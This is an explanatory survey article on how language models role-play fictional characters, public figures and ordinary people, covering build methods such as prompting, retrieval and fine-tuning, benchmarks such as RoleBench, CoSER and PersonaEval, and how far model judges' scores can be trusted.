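# How well language models imitate celebrities, fictional characters and ordinary people

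## What does it mean for a language model to imitate someone?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, and people often ask one to write in the voice of someone else, such as Sherlock Holmes, a serving prime minister or a dead grandmother. Researchers call this role-playing or persona simulation, and companies sell it as chat companions, game characters and "digital twins" of living people. The person or character whom a model imitates is the target, and fidelity is how closely the output matches that target. A chatbot can be fluent, engaging and emotionally deft and still sound nothing like its target. *From Persona to Personalization*, a survey of the field by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), distinguishes fidelity from general role-playing ability.

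### How a text predictor comes to speak as someone else

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To generate text, a program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that developers set in pre-training. During pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous collection of books, news, code and web pages, called the training data.

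Predicting text well requires some model of the people who write it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a speech by Barack Obama, which a program must have a model of Obama to continue well. To continue a thread on a web forum, the program has to simulate the goals and writing styles of the people posting there.

A prompt is the text that the model receives before it writes. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe how a prompt turns a model that predicts text into a conversational character. The developer opens with a preamble that introduces a dialogue and describes one of the speakers, adds sample exchanges, and leaves a cue for the user. The most plausible continuation is then what a person fitting that description would reply. A different description produces a different character, and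 the novels, biographies and interview transcripts in the training data supply the possible characters.

Shanahan and his co-authors compare this kind of imitation to improvised theatre, because the model never settles on one fully specified character in advance. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a chatbot asked to reveal its object names one that fits its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. The same presumably goes for a person's childhood. The training data determine where Obama grew up, but if the prompt doesn't say where a neighbour grew up, the model may well supply a town anyway, and another town on the next try.

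Their account describes a model that has only been pre-trained. Commercial chatbots have also gone through post-training, in which developers adjust the weights so that the model plays one helpful character by default. Marks and his co-authors call this character the Assistant. It can interfere when a user asks the model to play somebody else. Li, Leng and colleagues (2023) met this problem early in *ChatHaruhi*, a system for playing anime and television characters. The chatbot's default style kept appearing even when the prompt included a character's own dialogue.

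### Three kinds of target

Fictional characters have a canon, which is the original books, scripts or episodes that determine what is true of them. Public figures, living or dead, have left a large record of speech, writing or press coverage. Ordinary people have little or no public record, so a stranger cannot look up how they talk or think.

The survey by Chen and colleagues instead puts celebrities, historical figures and fictional characters into one class, "character persona". Its other two classes are demographic types ("You are a mathematician") and individuals whose personal data the system collects. This grouping makes sense for someone building a chatbot, since the material for Napoleon and for Hermione Granger comes from similar sources. It is less helpful for someone checking the chatbot's imitations, because a finished series of novels is a complete record of its characters,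 while a politician keeps talking and also has a private life.

Fame matters mainly because it leaves a public record, but people who aren't famous can leave one too. A blogger with forty readers may have put a million words online, quite possibly including some in the training data. A local official may appear in council minutes and two newspaper stories, which are enough for imitating her view on parking charges but no help with how she talks to her sister. Whether someone counts as a public figure can therefore depend on what the model is asked to imitate. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for imitations of individuals, drew 2,000 test cases from users of a Chinese microblogging site, with about fifteen earlier posts for each. Those users wrote in public but were not public figures in any useful sense.

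The size of the public record about a person or character is only a rough guide to what a given model has learned about them. Li Yunlong, the hero of the Chinese television series *Drawing Sword*, has an extensive canon, yet Li and colleagues picked him as a character about whom ChatGPT knew little. A large record can also be private. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 72,652 of one volunteer's private messages, spanning about ten years, which is more casual conversation than most celebrities have left behind.

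### What an imitation can get right or wrong

An imitation must first get the facts about its target right and stay within the limits of what the target knows. *CHARACTERBENCH* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores these separately, as "fact accuracy" (whether the reply is correct about the character) and "boundary consistency" (whether it stays inside the character's world). Models are prone to the second kind of failure because their training data covers far more than the character would know. *Character-LLM* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an ancient Roman who is asked for help with Python code. He should be baffled, and a model that starts programming has committed what the paper calls character hallucination. A subtler example is Sherlock Holmes, who in *A Study in Scarlet* does not know that the Earth goes round the Sun. A model that explains the solar system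 while playing early Holmes is therefore portraying him inaccurately, even if its Victorian prose is flawless.

Style is how the target expresses things. *RoleLLM* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) divides it into the use of a character's catchphrases and a broader resemblance to the character's sample dialogue. To imitate its pirate, a model must use "matey" and "ahoy" and also write gruff, colloquial sentences. Du and colleagues divide style into vocabulary, tone and syntax. Under content, they list consistency of opinion, recall of memories and soundness of reasoning.

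Opinions and choices are harder to fake by copying surface features. A model can use the pirate's vocabulary correctly and still have him vote differently on a mutiny than he would. Personality, meaning traits such as sociability or caution that hold across situations, is even harder to isolate because it shows only through the other components. Some researchers give the model a personality questionnaire. Zhou and colleagues left such tests out of their benchmark, reasoning that the tests require a very well-rounded profile and standardised conditions.

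How to check an imitation depends a lot on who the model is imitating. Suppose a model is asked to answer as a celebrity, a fictional character and an ordinary person, and each time the question is whether they would rather live in a big city or somewhere quieter.

Anyone can check an imitation of Sherlock Holmes against a finite set of stories. In "The Copper Beeches" he tells Watson that the vilest alleys of London have no worse record of sin than the smiling countryside, but in later stories he has retired to Sussex to keep bees. A good answer therefore depends on which Holmes the prompt asked for.

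Someone checking a model's imitation of a head of government can consult interviews, speeches, perhaps a memoir, and a list of places where the person has chosen to live. These sources may not include a direct answer about where the person would prefer to live. If they do, a speechwriter may have drafted it, and a leader who needs rural votes has reason to speak well of villages. The record is therefore better evidence of what the person would say in public than of what they would prefer.

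The checker has no published source to consult for Margaret Ellis at number 14. The checker can ask her, though she may answer differently next month. The checker can also ask people who know her, or get permission to read her messages. A stranger who can do none of these can judge only whether the reply sounds like a person. Guo and colleagues asked their volunteer nearly the same question, and the volunteer replied, in part, "Big cities. You get to meet all kinds of people". One of their simulations answered that big cities offer more possibilities. Another called it a tough question and asked it back. All three replies sound natural, and nothing in the text shows which one came from the volunteer.

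### Three ways to build an imitation

Li and colleagues wrote the task down in a form that covers the usual methods:

a = argmax P(a′ | s, D, q, H, Θ)

The reply a is the candidate a′ with the highest probability, given the instructions s, some passages D from the target's record, the question q, the conversation so far H, and the model's weights Θ. A builder can improve the instructions, the passages or the weights, and many systems combine more than one of these improvements.

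The simplest way to make a language model imitate someone is to write a better prompt. The prompt contains a profile describing the target, a few examples of the target's speech, and an instruction to answer in that voice. In 2023 users shared a stock prompt that named a character and told the model to use the character's tone, manner, vocabulary and knowledge. Li and colleagues objected that this relies entirely on what the model has already learned and does little to stop it from making things up. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write a description and a set of catchphrases for each role, then presented five sample exchanges as earlier turns of the conversation so that the model would continue in the same style. For an ordinary person, somebody has to gather the material first. *How Well Can LLMs Echo Us?* (Ng, Tse and colleagues, 2024) used a ten-question form about education and work, hobbies,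 values, memorable experiences, favourite books and music, and habits of speaking and writing. Prompting needs no training and can be used for a new target immediately, but the profile takes up part of the limited amount of text a model can process at once.

Retrieval is a way round the shortage. In ChatHaruhi it runs as follows:

1. The builder cuts the scripts into short scenes.
2. A second program converts each scene into a list of numbers, an embedding, such that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
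3. When a user asks something, the program converts the question in the same way and finds the scenes whose embeddings lie closest to it.
4. Those scenes go into the prompt as D, along with the instructions and the recent conversation, and the model writes its reply.

With GPT-3.5, the scenes had to fit into 1,500 tokens and the conversation into 1,200, or about six to ten exchanges. Today's models can take in far more, although ten years of messages is still a lot to put before every question. Retrieval also let the model play Li Yunlong effectively by putting suitable scenes in the prompt.

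Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, Θ. The builder collects examples of the target speaking and continues training the model on them, which makes the target's words more probable. Shao and colleagues did this for nine figures, including Beethoven, Cleopatra, Julius Caesar and Lord Voldemort. They used each figure's Wikipedia page as a profile and had GPT-3.5 propose scenes from the figure's life and write them out with dialogue and private thoughts. They then trained a separate copy of LLaMA 7B, a small open model, on each figure's 1,400 to 2,200 scenes. To train the model to feign ignorance, they included a few "protective" scenes in which someone keeps asking the character about things outside their era and the character responds with bewilderment. The Beethoven model therefore learned almost entirely from text GPT-3.5 had written, with hardly any of Beethoven's own prose.

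Retraining every weight for every target takes a lot of computation. The usual alternative is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For a large matrix of weights W, the add-on is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 4, meaning that B has four columns and A has four rows, the add-on holds 32,768. *LoRA* (2021) reports that the method cut the number of trainable weights for GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000. Guo and colleagues used rank 4 for their volunteer's messages after finding that full fine-tuning made the model substantially worse.

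Fine-tuning and retrieval seem to reproduce different aspects of a person. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, fine-tuning mainly helped with everyday chat, where brevity and phrasing count, while retrieval helped more with questions about opinions and preferences. Combining the two worked best. The comparison covered only one volunteer and one small model, so this difference is no more than a plausible hypothesis. One of its examples also suggests caution, because the answers differed in taste as well as manner. When the question was about films, the fine-tuned version's answer favoured mysteries and science fiction, the retrieval version's favoured action and fantasy, and the combined version's favoured science fiction such as *Interstellar*. It takes the volunteer or a friend to judge which answer is right.

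### Imitating you and adapting to you

Imitating a person is different from tailoring responses to that person, though the two are easy to confuse because both start from the same data. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes role-playing, where the persona belongs to the model, from personalization, where it belongs to the user. An assistant that suggests lentils because it has learned you are vegetarian is adapting to you, while an agent that turns down a barbecue invitation in your name, with the excuse you usually give, is imitating you. A good assistant need not sound like its user, so success at personalization is poor evidence that a model can imitate someone faithfully. Some products do both. *Who are you?* (2026) proposes agents that learn from a person's communications and past decisions to draft their emails and attend their routine meetings,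 so the agents' usefulness as assistants depends on the imitation.

### How the field chose its targets

Work on chatbots with personalities predates today's models. *The Oscars of AI Theater* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces it through Persona-Chat, a 2018 collection of about 10,000 dialogues by paid participants. Each persona was a few lines like "I am not a social person", and the aim was only for the chatbot not to contradict them.

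Large language models made detailed characters feasible, and many appeared in 2023. Shanahan and his co-authors published their account in May, ChatHaruhi followed in August with 32 characters, and Character-LLM and RoleLLM both appeared in October. RoleLLM had 100 roles from film and television scripts. The builders had practical reasons to prefer famous figures. Wikipedia pages and scripts were readily available, and familiarity to the model was sometimes an explicit criterion. Li and colleagues chose their first character, the anime heroine Haruhi Suzumiya, partly because ChatGPT already had some knowledge of her. For RoleLLM, human annotators checked that GPT-4 had good knowledge of each character before it wrote the descriptions.

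The aim has since widened from copying style to modelling personality, according to *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), which counts decision-making preferences among the things a role-playing agent should simulate. In April 2024, Ng and colleagues pointed out that researchers had concentrated on celebrities and fictional characters, whose data the models had probably seen in training, and had overlooked ordinary people. To address this, they introduced ECHO, a test in which a person's acquaintances judge the imitations. In *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, Peng and Chen (2026) still found methods for evaluating imitations of lesser-known people limited, largely because good data about such people are hard to collect.

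## How well do models play fictional characters, and can the scores be trusted?

Fiction was the natural first test of imitation because a canon supplies facts to check, often thousands of the character's own lines, and a record of what the character did at each turning point. Testers also don't need a fictional character's permission. They can stop the story just before a decision, have the model predict what happens next, and compare the prediction with the text.

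Fictional characters are in one respect easier to imitate than real people. *PersonaArena* (2026) points out that they often have exaggerated traits, which real people lack. A model can make a pirate sound partly right just by saying "ahoy" often, but most people have no such obvious verbal habit to copy. Success with fictional characters is therefore weak evidence that a model could imitate ordinary people.

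### Four ways to score a performance

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks for fictional characters differ mainly in what testers compare the model's output with: a reference text or scene, the preferences of a trained scorer, a personality profile, or the plot.

RoleBench, which Wang and colleagues released with RoleLLM, relies on reference texts. It holds 168,093 samples. In 147,609 of them the character has to handle an ordinary request that has nothing to do with the story, as when Hannibal Lecter counts the items in a list of fruit. The other 20,484 concern the character's own life. A program scores each reply with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. It finds the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order in the reply and the reference, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has L words, the reply m words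 and the reference n words, the usual balanced form of the score is

score = 2L / (m + n)

Suppose the reference is "Not on my ship, matey". The reply "Not aboard my vessel, matey" shares three of its five words and scores 0.6. "Not on my ship, sir" shares four and scores 0.8, although it no longer sounds like a pirate.

RoleBench's references are also not the characters' own lines. GPT-4 wrote the in-character answers to ordinary requests, and GPT-3.5 used the scripts to write the questions and answers about the characters' lives. Expert reviewers found that 77% of a sample correctly and elegantly captured the role's style, personality and knowledge. Scores measure word overlap with these references, so a high score means closeness to GPT's portrayal of the character. The GPT-4 system that wrote the style references was also tested, and it scored highest on style, with 57.6 against 32.9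 for a small model that Wang and his co-authors had trained on the data. Yet when three graduate students compared replies side by side, they preferred the small model's reply to the GPT-4 system's 52% of the time. The scores are now out of date, but their disagreement with the students' preferences is a good reason not to trust word overlap as a measure of imitation.

CoSER (2025) compares whole scenes and covers 17,966 characters from 771 books. According to *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), the model receives the circumstances of a scene and acts it out over many turns. A language model acting as judge then looks for flaws in consistency with the storyline, human-like behaviour, fidelity to the character, and the quality of the story, and grades the severity of each flaw from 1 to 5. Unlike word overlap, this method can credit a good line that the novelist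 never wrote, but every score depends on the judge's interpretation.

CharacterEval (2024) rates each reply on 12 dimensions using a reward model, which is a model trained on annotated examples to assign ratings. Feng, Dou and Kong (2025), in *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*, ran it with 4,564 samples for 77 characters, all in Chinese. In their runs, the Qwen2.5 models were weak at bringing out the character's knowledge, expressing personality and varying their language. Such a reward model costs little to run, but its ratings reflect the annotators' taste and may be unreliable for characters unlike those in its training examples.

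InCharacter (2024) gives a model a personality interview while it plays a character, and a model judge works out the personality from the answers. It covers 32 characters and 14 psychological questionnaires, including one for the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). With only 32 characters, a single changed verdict moves the accuracy by three percentage points. The correct answers also depend on readers' judgement, since readers have to decide how extraverted Holmes is, for example. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, add that a static interview misses how a character behaves in spontaneous conversation, where the right behaviour depends on the situation.

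LifeChoice (2024) doesn't use a judge. The model receives a character's biography, a situation and a list of options, and is marked correct if it picks the option the character chose in the book. The newest scores come from *MEMROLE* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,000 LifeChoice questions and 200 CoSER conversations of 20 turns each, with GPT-5.5 as the judge for CoSER. In the table, CoSER-70B is a model that CoSER's developers trained for role-play, and the last column shows the results when the prompt also stated the character's motivation.

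| Model | CoSER (0–100) | LifeChoice (% correct) | LifeChoice with motivation (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.1 | 85.1 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 78.8 | 97.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4 | 73.7 | 97.4 |
| CoSER-70B | 36.2 | 79.3 | 97.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.2 | 71.7 | 94.7 |

CoSER-70B is far behind GPT-5.4 at acting out a scene but more than five points ahead of it at predicting decisions. The two benchmarks evidently measure different abilities, so anyone claiming that one model "plays characters better" than another should specify the test. Familiarity with the books may also raise some LifeChoice scores, which is one reason some researchers now remove characters' names from their tests.

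The results in the last column have two possible explanations. Models may be good at acting on a motive but bad at working one out, or a stated motive may give the answer away, since a character who "wants to protect her brother" will probably not hand him over. Li, Cheng and their co-authors worried about the second possibility in their own benchmark, and removed from the prompts anything that disclosed the character's decision or motive, or the outcome of the scene.

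### What models still get wrong

A model can fail at playing a character by showing knowledge the character doesn't have. The previous section gave the example of a Roman who writes Python, but the harder cases involve knowledge from the character's own story. *Staying in Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a correct deduction that Holmes makes at Baker Street while Inspector Lestrade is elsewhere. A model playing Lestrade would be out of character if it confirmed that deduction.

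The test for this has 4,386 multiple-choice questions on eight novels. Each question is put to a particular character at a particular point in the story and has four possible answers, plus a fifth option to refuse because the character cannot answer from their own knowledge. The character could know the answer to 2,442 of the questions, and the right response to the other 1,944 is to refuse. Without any text to look up, the model answered 36.4% of the first group correctly and refused 38.2% of the second. Three other systems retrieved passages from the book but did not check whether the character had been present for the events described. They answered between 64% and 66% of the first group correctly, but refused only between 9% and 11% of the second.

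Tang and colleagues then built a system that tags every fact with the characters who could know it because they took part, looked on, belonged to the right organisation or shared the common knowledge of that world. It answered 68.1% of the answerable questions and refused 81.2% of the others. That is a large improvement, but the same kind of tag also determined which questions counted as unanswerable, so the refusal score partly measures how well the system follows its own tags. The result does show that the problem can be handled by recording who could know each fact, though someone has to do this for each novel.

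Characters also change over the course of a novel, and a model may play the right character at the wrong age. *ARCANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built around such changes. It contains 570 character arcs, covering 87 characters in 19 novels, and each arc follows one psychological dimension through several phases of the book. One of Harry Potter's arcs runs from punishing wrongdoers to forgiving them. The 4,854 test items put the same situation to the character at every phase. In one, a former bully gets in touch after ten years and asks for help. The early Harry should refuse, a later one should hesitate, and the last should agree. A model with a fixed idea of Harry will give much the same answer each time.

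For each phase, a model judge compares the reply's action and reasoning with a reference, and it also scores the sequence of replies as a whole. The main results cover 1,754 items on 25 characters from five novels. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 52.4 out of 100 when given only the character's identity and the chapter. Summaries, retrieved passages and other kinds of context raised this to 57.7 at best, and a description of the arc up to that chapter raised it to 62.4. The arc description added 7.7 points when the situation lay outside the book's world, but only 0.5 points over the best alternative for scenes taken from the novel, where retrieval can find the passage itself.

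In a control experiment on a smaller sample, Song and his co-authors cut the arc down to the name of the dimension and the character's current phase. With this short hint, two of the three models scored within 2.6 points of their results with the full description on every measure. Another character's arc in the same format did not bring the same gains. These models seem able to act out a stage of someone's life when told which stage it is, but much worse at working out the stage themselves.

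The same automatic pipeline produced both the arcs and the reference replies, so a model that reads the arc gets help from the system that wrote the replies it is scored against. Human annotators checked the arcs for the five novels and accepted 205 of 223. Song and colleagues also concede that each arc is one account of a character and that other readings are defensible. Many readers would dispute, for example, the claim that Harry ends Book 5 in a forgiving mood.

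There is less evidence on drift towards generic replies. Song and his co-authors call it a widely reported failure in which the model gradually loses hold of the character even though the description is still in the prompt. The 2026 papers mostly offer examples. *ACTOR* (2026) prints extracts from a CoSER scene about the model of a dome. A small Qwen model starts well, but then one character, Tommaso, addresses himself by name, and soon both speakers are declaring their shared purpose and repeating nearly the same handshake. With CoSER-8B, a model of similar size trained for role-play, the conversation reaches a question about the dome's shape and then turns to general reassurance. These extracts are a selection, so they illustrate the fault but don't show how common it is.

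A related fault is giving a character only one mood. In the first chapter of *A Study in Scarlet*, Holmes greets Watson in high excitement over an experiment, and moments later coolly deduces that he has been in Afghanistan. Tang and colleagues argue that a fixed profile such as "cold and analytical", which is meant to keep the model in character, produces a recognisable Holmes who never gets excited.

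### Do reasoning models play characters better?

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, either because the prompt asks them to (chain-of-thought prompting) or because their developers trained them to. Evidence from early 2025 suggested that this could hurt role-play. Feng and colleagues tested 24 models on six benchmarks and compared direct replies with chain-of-thought replies for 17 of the models. Reasoning was more likely to lower the score than to raise it on four of the benchmarks, but it helped on InCharacter and RoleBench. Models with built-in reasoning, such as o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, generally did poorly. After reading failed cases from a small Qwen model, Feng and colleagues attributed the lower scores to divided attention and a shift towards orderly, formal prose. In their example, someone tells Jack Sparrow that his boat has been stolen, and the direct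 reply calls it "temporarily misplaced", while the reply with reasoning explains that he will steal it back.

Those models are now old, and later evidence suggests that step-by-step reasoning slightly improves role-play. Li, Cheng and their co-authors gave Qwen3-32B the same scenes with and without reasoning, and its average dialogue score rose from 48.5 to 49.9 with it. The score reached 52.0 when the prompt told the model to reason in a set order, first understanding the situation, then deciding which memories were relevant, and then planning the reply. They also trained three versions of the 8B model on identical target replies. The version trained only on the replies scored 44.2, the one that also saw free-form reasoning scored 45.7, and the one that saw ordered reasoning scored 46.8.

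Feng and colleagues found that reasoning hurt performance even on a multiple-choice test of characters' motives, which doesn't measure speaking style. This result doesn't fit the explanation that reasoning improves a character's decisions but worsens how the character talks, which would otherwise reconcile the two papers. The safer conclusion is that reasoning modestly helps some newer models, mostly when it is about the character's own history, and that a model's skill at mathematics is a poor reason to choose it for role-play.

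### Can a model judge tell who is speaking?

Most of the results so far depend on a model judge. CoSER and ArcANE would be hard to run without one, because no panel of people will read thousands of long conversations every time a new model appears. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such judges can recognise a character from what the character says, a skill the job seems to require.

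Each item in their test is a two-turn exchange in which only the first speaker is named. The judge sees profiles of four candidates and divides 100% of its confidence among them, and the candidate with the largest share counts as its answer. The test has 26,208 items from the English novels behind CoSER, 1,658 from Chinese screenplays, and 699 from a video series in which experts explain a subject at five levels, from child to fellow expert. For the video items, the judge has to pick the level.

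The researchers deliberately made the items hard. For the novels and screenplays, they used embeddings to find the wrong candidates whose profiles most resembled the right one. They dropped replies shorter than 25 tokens. Then they discarded every item on which the model Qwen-max had more than 50% confidence in the right answer. That reduced more than 110,000 items to 28,565.

Guessing among four candidates would score 25%. GPT-3.5, which early role-play papers used as a judge, scored 33.4%. GPT-4o scored 40.9%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 62.0%, DeepSeek-R1 64.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, 68.8%. Twenty volunteers, half undergraduates and half doctoral students, averaged 90.8%.

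One published case shows the kind of mistake the models made. Harry Potter wonders to himself why Ron doesn't understand, then insists aloud that Malfoy is up to something. The unnamed speaker who answers that Harry is "getting a bit obsessed" is Ron, but a June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro put 75% on Hermione and 10% on Ron, reasoning that the reply was too measured for him. In another case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose Ron even though the speaker refers to "Mr. Weasley", whom Ron would have called "Dad".

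The gap between Gemini's 68.8% and the volunteers' 90.8% is less exact than it looks, because they answered different sets of questions. Gemini's score comes from the full benchmark, while the volunteers saw only 50 items, all of which DeepSeek-R1 had answered wrongly with high confidence. DeepSeek-R1 would score zero on that set. Zhou and colleagues defend the choice as conservative, since the volunteers faced only hard items. But the items were hard for one model, and there is no particular reason to expect them to be hard for people. Testing people on a model's mistakes makes them look good if they tend to make different ones.

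The volunteers' average also comes almost entirely from novels, which supplied 45 of the 50 questions. They scored 93% on those and 60% on the three screenplay questions. The screenplay score is about the same as Gemini's on the whole screenplay track, but three questions are too few for a reliable comparison, and the volunteers could use translation tools.

The answer key also has faults. For a scene from *A Storm of Swords*, it lists Tywin Lannister as the correct answer, but the speaker must be Tyrion, as the paper's own analysis shows. The same item lists "Tywin Lannister" and "Lord Tywin Lannister" as separate candidates, and another lists both "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn". If such errors are common, even a perfect judge would score below 100%.

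Even so, the models of 2025 read dialogue poorly. Several of the published mistakes are plain misreadings, and 41% is a low score when guessing gets 25%, even on items selected for difficulty. But these scores may not apply to later models. The judges in the 2026 papers, such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, are newer than any model in Zhou and colleagues' test, where scores were rising steeply. Reasoning also helped a good deal. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scored 54.0%, against 37.7% for Qwen2.5-32B. Fine-tuning on role-play data made two commercial models worse at the task, so training a model to play characters evidently doesn't make it better at judging them.

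### What the judges' mistakes do to the scores

A judge may be able to score a performance even if it could not identify the character from the dialogue alone. Zhou and his co-authors argue that a judge that cannot tell who is speaking cannot say how well the part is played, but benchmarks normally give the judge the speaker's name. With that name, a reader who could not pick Ron out of four profiles may still notice when he starts talking like a solicitor.

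The direction of the mistakes is more worrying than their number, because random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of replies, but a consistent preference does not. In the Harry Potter case, Gemini rejected the real Ron because his line was not typical enough of Ron. A judge that did this consistently would score exaggerated imitations above the author's own dialogue, and a larger benchmark would only make the wrong ranking look more reliable. Li, Wei and their co-authors describe a similar tendency for judges to overrate replies that are fluent and helpful but out of character.

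Direct comparisons with people give some support to model judges. Li, Cheng and their co-authors checked their judge against human experts on 300 replies and found agreement in 89.4% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77. They also had 20 people familiar with this kind of role-play rate six models on a scale of 1 to 10, and these ratings put the models in the same order as the judge had. But the judge found a much larger gap between the top two models. It put the first, which was the researchers' own, more than 11 points out of 100 ahead of the second, while the people gave them 7.02 and 6.78 out of 10.

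As a second check, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 marked the same transcripts as GPT-5.5. The three judges' scores matched on which models were clearly better but differed on the order of two that were nearly level. Claude showed no obvious favouritism, giving its own performances 72.0 where GPT-5.5 gave them 72.5. Absolute scores did vary by judge, as DeepSeek gave the same performances 79.4.

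Song and his co-authors also report human support, but it is weaker. Their annotators found the judge's verdict plausible on 87.1% of 70 items. On a smaller set, the annotators' own scores correlated with the judge's at 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match, but they could see the judge's verdict while scoring. People tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, so the 0.96 is weak evidence of how they would have scored without seeing the verdict.

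In the same paper, three judges clearly disagreed about one effect of extra training. Song and his co-authors trained one of their models further, rewarding faithful replies at each phase of an arc, and the judges compared it with the version before. All three recorded gains of about nine points on the qualities the training had rewarded. On development from phase to phase, one judge recorded a gain of 5.7 points and the other two recorded losses of 5.0 and 5.8, so anyone who had used only the first judge would have reported an improvement.

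A large gap on CoSER, such as the 36 points between GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B, is very probably real, but the gap of less than two points between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 is too small to interpret. A score of 62 has no meaning by itself, because another judge might well have given 69. LifeChoice and the knowledge questions from Tang and colleagues avoid these problems because they have fixed answers, but multiple-choice questions can test only a small part of playing a character.

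### Scoring one dimension at a time

Li, Wei and their co-authors argue that asking a judge for one overall mark lets fluency make up for errors. Their alternative, PRISM, splits the judgement into three dimensions: the speaker's intention, attitude to the other person and use of language. For each dimension, the evaluating model sees three descriptions, one that fits the target (A), one that is mixed or unclear (B) and one that does not fit (C). For a warm, cooperative target, "accommodating" might describe a fitting attitude and "blunt" the opposite.

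The evaluator never writes out a verdict. The program reads off the log-probability s that the model assigns to each label y, and converts the three values into shares that add up to 1:

q_d(y) = exp(s_d(y)) / [exp(s_d(A)) + exp(s_d(B)) + exp(s_d(C))]

The final score is the average of q_d(A) over the three dimensions. A reply that gets 0.9 for purpose, 0.3 for attitude and 0.9 for language scores 0.7, and the tester can see that attitude lowered the score.

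On the hardest of the paper's three test sets, the evaluator had to rank one suitable reply above two plausible alternatives. An open Qwen2.5 model did this in 36.5% of cases when it gave ordinary marks out of five and in 68.2% when it used PRISM. GPT-5.4 reached 46.6% at best when it marked replies directly. Human annotators reached 75.0% on a sample of 50 cases.

The comparison with GPT-5.4 overstates PRISM's advantage because this measure counts every tie for first place as a failure. A judge that marks out of five often gives two replies the same mark, while PRISM's scores are long decimals and hardly ever tie. The paper also reports a measure that compares replies in pairs and gives half credit for a tie. On that measure, PRISM scores 80.9 and GPT-5.4 scores 79.1, so most of the lead disappears. Human annotators score 90.5. PRISM's gain over the same Qwen model's direct marks also shrinks,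 but is still 9.2 points (80.9 against 71.7).

PRISM also doesn't directly answer Zhou and colleagues. Two of its three test sets use bare personality traits, such as "high agreeableness", instead of characters. The third includes characters such as Pinocchio, and on that set GPT-5.4 is slightly ahead on the pairwise measure, 93.6 to 91.1. PRISM also needs the evaluator's internal probabilities, so it suits open models better than closed ones. Li, Wei and colleagues suggest that closed models might approximate it by reasoning through the dimensions in words. When they tried a prompt of that kind on GPT-5.4, its share of correct rankings on the hardest set rose from 44.6% to 46.6%.

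## How well do models imitate celebrities and other public figures?

Public figures often leave far more material than any fictional character, but they contradict themselves, change their minds and read out words that other people wrote.

Barack Obama's views on same-sex marriage illustrate all these difficulties. As a candidate for the Illinois senate in 1996, he told a newspaper that he favoured legalising it. Running for president in 2008, he said that marriage was between a man and a woman, and in 2012 he endorsed same-sex marriage. His adviser David Axelrod later wrote that Obama had concealed his real view in 2008 for political reasons. Obama replied that Axelrod was mixing up his personal feelings with his position. A model asked to speak as Obama on this subject needs to know which date to speak from. Even then, it can learn only his public position from his speeches, which may have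 differed from his personal feelings.

Models find it especially hard to imitate public figures who have recently changed their minds. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), which discusses models imitating groups such as physicists, points out that language models primarily reflect the past views in their training data. If a politician reversed a policy last month, there may be ten years of text supporting the old one. Retrieving recent statements can make the imitation more current, provided the system finds the right ones.

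An imitation of a public figure can be believable, agree with the person's record, or predict what the person will say. Each of these needs a different test, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another. Suppose someone asks a model imitating a health minister about nurses' pay. Television viewers may find the answer believable, while a journalist with a file of the minister's speeches may find that it contradicts them. If the government changes its policy next month, the answer may or may not match what the minister says then.

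### Convincing the public

In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) tested how believable a model's impersonations are, using 520 answers from *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which a panel takes questions from the audience. The answers came from 112 people, about half of them politicians and the rest mostly business people, journalists, doctors and writers. For each question, the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo the first paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia page and told it to reply as that person in about 200 words. They only prompted the model, although 404 Media later described it as trained on the programme.

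The researchers recruited 948 people as a cross-section of the British public and told them that the material came from *Question Time*, without mentioning AI. Some participants rated single answers for authenticity, meaning how likely the named speaker was to have really said them. Others compared the real answer and the imitation side by side. The journal version, *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (2026), reports the results as an effect size r, which is 0 when the ratings favour neither kind of answer and 1 when every difference goes the same way. Participants rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers, with r = 0.55 for single answers and 0.28 for side-by-side comparisons. The imitations led by more on coherence and relevance, with r between 0.79 and 0.87.

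An imitation can't be more like a person than the person is, so these ratings must partly reflect what the participants expected a public figure to sound like. The real speakers were also at a disadvantage because they were talking live under pressure, while the participants read transcripts. They said things like "I think" much more often, while GPT-4 Turbo used more abstract nouns, a wider vocabulary and more words from the question, but the participants didn't rate the imitations lower for these differences.

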